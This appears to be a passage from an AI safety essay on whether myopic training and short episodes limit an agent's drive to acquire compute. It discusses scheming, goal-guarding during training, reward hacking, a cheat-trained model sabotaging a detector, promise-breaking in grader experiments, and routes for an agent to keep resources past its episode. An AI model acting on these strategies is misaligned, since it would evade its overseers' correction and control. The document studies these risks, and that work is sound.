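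These two kinds of model behave identically when the only reward comes at the end of the episode. If the lorry agent earns 9 at the end for a plan made with rented processors and 4 for one made without them, the return for its first action is also 9 or 4. A model that cares only about that action will rent, as will one that cares about the whole episode. If developers use MONA instead and the overseer sees no use for the processors, renting returns −1 and not renting returns 0, so a model that cares only about its first action will not rent.

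Mallen suggests that developers could deliberately use MONA to create return-on-the-action seekers. When deploying such a model, they could set the approval to zero and tell the model that each action's return now equals the final reward. The model would then maximize each action's return by working towards the final reward, which would make it as useful as an on-episode reward seeker. It might also be safer, because taking over the world in a single action is close to impossible. The model could still cooperate across actions on a takeover, but it would have less room within each action to work out a joint plan. Mallen doesn't find this very reassuring, because the arguments that such cooperation would be difficult are fragile.

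Even if the proposal makes a takeover less likely, it doesn't reduce the incentive to rent processors. With the approval set to zero, renting them gets full credit for the better plan. A model that was "just as useful" would rent them for the same reason as an on-episode reward seeker. To discourage renting, developers would have to keep the approval switched on and accept a less useful model.

Developers might also create return-on-the-action seekers by accident. Many training algorithms limit how much credit or blame a single action can receive, and Mallen notes that this can make the incentives for different actions in the same episode conflict slightly. He thinks such a model is somewhat less plausible if each action is a single token, because it can do little computation per token.

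### How far current training is from these designs

Language models are normally trained with a single reward at the end of the episode, which is close to the opposite of single-step reward. If the lorry agent orders processors in its first step, training gives that order part of the credit for the plan the agent hands in 960 steps later. Ordinary training therefore reinforces any acquisition that reliably increases the reward within the eight hours. Training a chatbot on single replies is more myopic, because a rater can score each reply without seeing what follows.

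Some developers also grade the individual steps of a model's work, but this alone doesn't make training myopic. The ordinary agents in Farquhar and colleagues' language-model experiments got the same grades for each step as the MONA agents. They still learned to cheat, because training also credited their first step with the reward from the second.

Switching to MONA would require little new code. The team split each recorded episode into one-step episodes, added the approval where the reward didn't already include it, and trained the model as usual. Getting a good forecast for every step of a long task is harder. The language models in the experiments took only two steps per episode and the agent on the grid took at most 50, so the results are little evidence of how well MONA would work over 960 steps.

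## Whether training on short episodes produces short-horizon goals

Myopic training doesn't guarantee a myopic agent, meaning one whose own goal extends only a short time ahead. If the lorry agent is trained on eight-hour episodes but ends up with the goal of keeping deliveries cheap for years, we can infer little from the episode length about how much compute it has reason to acquire.

### Goals that look the same in training

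Carlsmith imagines a model that developers train to collect gold coins in each episode. The model might learn to want coins only within the episode, or over all time. If it doesn't know that other episodes exist, or rarely has a chance to give up coins now for more coins later, both goals lead to the same behaviour and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either goal.

The lorry agent is in the same position if its developers close its cloud account and delete its files after every episode. An agent that wants cheap deliveries for years cannot affect next year's deliveries during training, so it works on today's plan, just as an agent that cares only about today's score would. The two agents behave differently only once they can do something with lasting effects.

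Researchers have seen the same kind of gap with place instead of time. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a case in which developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right rather than to look for the coin.

### Goals without a time limit

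In Carlsmith's account, a model can develop a goal that extends beyond the training episode in two ways. The goal may arise on its own and persist because the model still scores well enough in training, or training may extend the time horizon of an existing goal because the longer horizon improves the model's score.

A model trained on short episodes might learn a goal with no time limit because most goals don't have one. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem. It could naturally learn the goal "solve this problem", and it may still care whether the problem gets solved after the five minutes are up. Making the model indifferent to everything after that point would take extra work, which developers may not know how to do.

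The model may also measure time in units other than clock time. Carlsmith describes an assistant that learns to finish each task within 100 clicks or keystrokes. If a user takes weeks to reply, those 100 clicks can span months. The lorry agent might learn to care about the next 960 steps, which take eight hours in training but could take a year if the agent can pause between them. Carlsmith thinks this makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if it stops at a particular point in calendar time.

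The model may also have no clear goal for much of its training, only habits and impulses that favour coins. It may later reflect on these and decide that it wants as many coins as possible, for ever. Some people have adopted very long-term goals after this kind of reflection. But Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the comparison, because many people never reflect like this and many who do still choose to focus on the near future.

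Goals that extend beyond the episode may not last, mainly because pursuing them can reduce the model's reward. If the maths model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within the next century, it gets no reward, and training makes that behaviour less likely. Developers can create such situations on purpose. For example, they could offer the lorry agent the chance to spend its last hour ordering machines for the next day. An agent that produces one unit an hour and accepts the offer finishes with seven units instead of eight, so training discourages accepting.

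The timing of this training matters because once a model understands that it is in training and that training can change its goals, it may turn down the offer to protect the long-term goal that would otherwise have made it accept. Its behaviour then no longer shows whether it still has that goal.

### Goals that training lengthens

Carlsmith's other route starts with a model that already understands its training but has a short-term goal that doesn't quite match the reward, such as satisfying its curiosity during the episode. Training could correct the mismatch by giving the model the goal its developers intended. It could also make the model want to satisfy its curiosity far into the future. The model would then aim for high reward so that it could get through training with its goal intact.

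It isn't clear that training could turn a short-term goal, such as curiosity, into a long-term one. Each update changes a model only slightly, in a direction that raises reward, and making its curiosity last slightly longer may not raise reward. Carlsmith compares this to turning someone who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the far future by making tiny changes to his synapses. He doesn't rule it out, because people are bad at judging what a long series of small improvements can produce, as when some thought that eyes could not have evolved.

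Training could also lengthen the time horizon of a model's goals because scheming earns reward. This is less likely, but it would give the model a stronger reason to acquire compute, because it would tend to produce the goals that extra processors help most. Carlsmith expects resource-hungry goals, such as maximising something over all of space and time, to motivate scheming more reliably than modest ones.

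### Simplicity and speed

Some researchers expect training to favour simple goals and see this as a reason to expect long-term ones. A huge variety of long-term goals would give a model reason to perform well in training, so the simplest of them is probably simpler than the goal the developers intended.

Carlsmith accepts this but thinks the advantage of a simpler goal is tiny. Suppose a model knows 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, and could adopt any of them as its goal. A 50-bit label can pick out any one of them. If each bit takes up one parameter (an adjustable number in the model), then choosing the simplest possible goal saves roughly 50 parameters at most, in a model that may have a trillion. This is a rough illustration, but the saving would still be small if the estimate were a thousand times too low.

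A tight deadline in training might discourage long-term goals, though it can't rule them out. A model that behaves well for the sake of a long-term goal has to work out that good behaviour serves that goal, and keep checking whether the time has come to stop behaving well. This extra reasoning could lower its score. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the benefit of having a simpler goal, and suggests that developers could increase the disadvantage by putting models under more time pressure. The effect would weaken as models get faster. Five minutes of such reasoning is about 1% of an eight-hour episode, but a model that thinks ten times as fast would need only 30 seconds.

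Carlsmith estimates an overall probability of about 25% that a somewhat better-than-human model, trained by standard methods on varied long tasks, would perform well in large part to gain power later. He thinks training on shorter tasks would lower the risk.

### Developers who want long-term planners

Many developers will want agents that pursue long-term results, and one way to get them is to lengthen the episodes. A month-long episode doesn't directly train a model to care about the following year, but Carlsmith thinks it makes beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, because the model gets used to thinking about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them.

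A company that wants an agent to maximise next year's profit can't run thousands of year-long episodes, but it could reward the agent today for actions that its staff expect to be profitable, much as an overseer in MONA rewards an action according to a forecast. The agent might then learn to care about next year's profit, even though every episode was short. Or it might learn to care only about the staff's opinion. Because forecasts are less exact than results, the staff may not be able to tell which of several long-term goals they are teaching.

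Some safety training has a similar aim. Developers want a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb will not go off for ten years. They teach this in short conversations but want the model to take into account harms that occur long after a conversation ends.

Carlsmith argues that people can often get long-term results from a model with only short-term goals. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars legally within a year and can recognise a good next step but can't think of one. A model whose only goal is approval for its current suggestion will offer good next steps, and a year of these steps adds up to a plan. The plan may well involve buying a great deal of compute, but having that compute next year doesn't serve the model's own goal, and a person approves each purchase. The method fails if the person can't tell good steps from bad ones.

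### Whether short-sighted maximisers are unnatural

A participant in one online debate suggested that an agent could be very good at reasoning about consequences while strongly preferring the present. It would never sacrifice reward now for reward later, so the instrumental convergence thesis would not apply to it.

A critic replied that such an agent is possible but very unnatural, because long-term thinking is convergent, in that the reasoning that makes things happen in the near term also works for the long term. The critic said that nobody knows how to separate thinking about the distant future from caring about it, and that the first thousand programs anyone found that did the former would also do the latter. The first participant appealed to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent's intelligence and its goals can vary independently, and argued that if one AI system could want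 as many paperclips as possible over all time, another could surely prefer one paperclip now to a hundred in a minute. The critic answered that nobody knows how to train either system on purpose.

The claim about the first thousand programs is a guess, and it shares a weakness with other arguments that count possibilities, which is that training doesn't pick programs at random. Carlsmith's adviser, which plans a year ahead to get approval today, is at least a coherent example of long-term thinking without long-term concern. But the critic is right that describing a short-sighted agent doesn't help anyone build one. The first participant also expected too much of short-sightedness, since even an extreme preference for the present doesn't deter an agent from acquiring compute if it can keep working while new processors arrive.

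### Reward now, or reward for every copy

A model that wants reward could want it only for the current episode, or for every copy of itself in every episode. An online analysis published in 2026 considers which is more likely.

It suggests that models may start with the wider goal. The text they learn from usually refers to an AI system by a single name, and developers often train a consistent character before most of the reinforcement learning. "My reward" might therefore mean the reward of all copies of the model. Some weak evidence for this comes from a model that researchers had deliberately taught to cheat. When they asked it to help build a cheating detector, it weakened the detector, although nobody would use the detector on that episode.

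The effect of training depends on whether episodes affect each other. Suppose developers reward a model in a separate episode for honestly confessing what it did in an earlier one. A model that wants reward for all its copies may hide a successful cheat so that developers don't block it, and it then loses the reward for confessing. Or suppose several copies work on the same program and developers score each on its own part, so a copy that stops to help another gets a lower score. In both cases, wanting reward for all copies lowers the reward the model gets in the current episode. Training may then narrow the model's concern to that episode, or it may teach the model to keep the wider goal while acting as if its concern were narrow, a behavior researchers call goal-guarding.

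If episodes never affect each other, the wider goal doesn't change any action, so it doesn't reduce reward and can persist without the model having to hide it. The analysis describes much of current training as isolated in this way, but predicts that interaction between episodes will become more common as developers train copies to work together.

This complicates the advice to reset everything between episodes. Closing the lorry agent's cloud account prevents training from rewarding it for machines left running from an earlier episode. But it also means that training can't penalise the agent for trying to leave machines to a successor. Krueger and colleagues' context swapping, which passes each agent's investments to a different agent, keeps that penalty possible.

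For models of the near future that do seek reward, the analysis gives these probabilities:

| What the model wants | Probability |
|---|---|
| Reward on the current episode only | 55% |
| Reward beyond the episode, without guarding the goal | 20% |
| Reward beyond the episode, while guarding the goal | 25% |

Training on short episodes is more likely to produce a goal limited to the current episode than a wider one, because near-future models will probably be bad at protecting their goals, their sense of self seems easy to change, and some interaction between episodes is likely. However, a model protecting a wider goal tries to pass its developers' tests so that it will be released, while a model that cares only about the current episode has no reason to care whether it is released. A narrow goal could also widen after release if copies of the model leave notes for one another.

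These figures are one tentative judgement rather than experimental results, and they apply only to models that seek reward for its own sake. Even so, an estimated 45% chance that such a model cares about something after the episode is far too high for developers to assume that short episodes have produced short-horizon goals.

### An experiment on reward-seeking

There is better evidence on whether models seek reward at all. Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work.

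Telling a model what the grader wants doesn't work well, because the model may not believe it or may recognise that it is being tested. The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented the grader's preferences as fact. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite, while another copy learned the reverse. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, both are following the grader rather than the users. Without this conflict, a model might adopt the grader's preferred style only because it assumed that users wanted it too.

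The researchers tested four versions of a model saved during a single training run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

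Another test involved honesty. The model needed a certain editing tool to finish a programming task, but it first had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

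The late version broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents. So the belief that the grader rewards honesty made the model far more honest.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The average gap in the grader's favour on one coding-style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tests. In a version of the model Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points.

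This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care more about its grader, although it comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. It doesn't show over what time span the model wants reward, because the documents described what the grader rewards but not when. A model would follow the grader whether it wanted a high score on the current task, high scores for all its copies, or a good record that protects some unrelated long-term goal. Højmark and colleagues note that their definition doesn't separate wanting reward for its own sake from wanting it as a means. A similar experiment could probably test the time span by using documents in which one coding style gets more reward now and the other gets more reward for later copies.

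### What models say about waiting

Other studies have tested how models value future rewards, usually by asking them to choose between imaginary sums of money paid at different times. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used such choices to estimate how quickly each model discounts later rewards. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, and such curves fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The researchers conclude that larger models give considerable weight to the future. However, they left out models whose answers were inconsistent, and a good fit to a hyperbolic curve doesn't show how steeply a model discounts.

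Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) estimated how steeply language models and people discount future rewards in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. Using the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + *kt*) for a reward delayed by time *t*, they found *k* below 0.005 for language models and about 0.013 for people. If *t* is in days, as is usual for the questionnaire they used, a reward loses half its value after 77 days for people and after more than 200 days for the models. Deterring the five-minute, tenfold rental required a half-life of about 90 seconds. If these answers reflect the models' preferences, today's models discount far too slowly for discounting to limit their demand for compute.

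But the answers may be weak evidence of the models' own time preferences. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had models reason step by step, a smaller model became less patient and a larger one more patient. A consistent discounter should be more willing to wait when the later sum is larger or the delay is shorter, but most of the models in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) didn't show this pattern. In an exchange printed in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model explained its choices by describing how humans value immediate rewards, and mentioned hyperbolic discounting. It may have been repeating descriptions of people from its training data.

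Models also differ in whether they can apply a deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. In some cases they set a deadline between one and five years away, so that only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, still chose the larger sum about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. This shows that capable models can follow a deadline someone gives them, but not that their own goals have one.

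#### From answers to actions

People often say they prefer one thing and then choose another. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) hypothesizes that language models do the same, and compares the principles they state with their choices in concrete scenarios. But if a choice has no consequences, it is still only a stated preference. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) criticizes most earlier work on these grounds and requires 20 models to carry out the tasks they choose. The models had similar preferences, such as for explaining concepts and troubleshooting. This method is closer to observing real behavior, but the study covers preferences about kinds of work, not about delays.

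How well stated preferences predict choices also depends on how researchers ask. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that when models could decline to state a preference, the preferences they did state predicted their forced choices much better. When models could also decline to choose, the correlation fell to about zero or below.

A model that chooses $100 next year over $50 today doesn't have to wait for the money and can't spend it, so its answer is weak evidence about whether it would give up an hour of work to get more processors. A more useful test would let agents acquire compute, vary how much time they have to use it, and see when they stop acquiring it.

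### Which horizon to use for compute

If the learned goal outlasts the episode, the payback condition must use the goal's horizon rather than the length of the training episodes. The table gives the longest delay an agent should accept if it stops work while it acquires compute and can then use that compute until its horizon.

| Speed-up | Goal covers eight hours | Goal covers one year |
|---|---|---|
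| 1% | Under 5 minutes | 3.6 days |
| 2 times | 4 hours | 6 months |
| 10 times | 7.2 hours | 11 months |

For an agent with a year-long goal, acquiring machines that take three weeks to arrive is well worthwhile, and so is reinvestment, even if capacity takes ten days to double.

These figures assume that something can keep working towards the goal after the run ends, such as a rented machine, a later copy of the agent, or a person following its instructions. If developers can cut off all of these, an agent with a year-long goal has only eight hours in which compute is useful to it. This would limit its incentive to acquire compute even when training has failed to give it a short-horizon goal.

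A longer horizon can also reduce the need for compute. The agent with a 20-hour job doesn't need to buy processors if it only wants the job done eventually and can continue tomorrow.

An agent with a long-term goal would also acquire compute more carefully, because it has more to lose if someone later catches it taking machines. So if the lorry agent leaves unguarded processors alone throughout its eight-hour tests, it may have no use for them, or its goal may extend far enough into the future to make waiting worthwhile.
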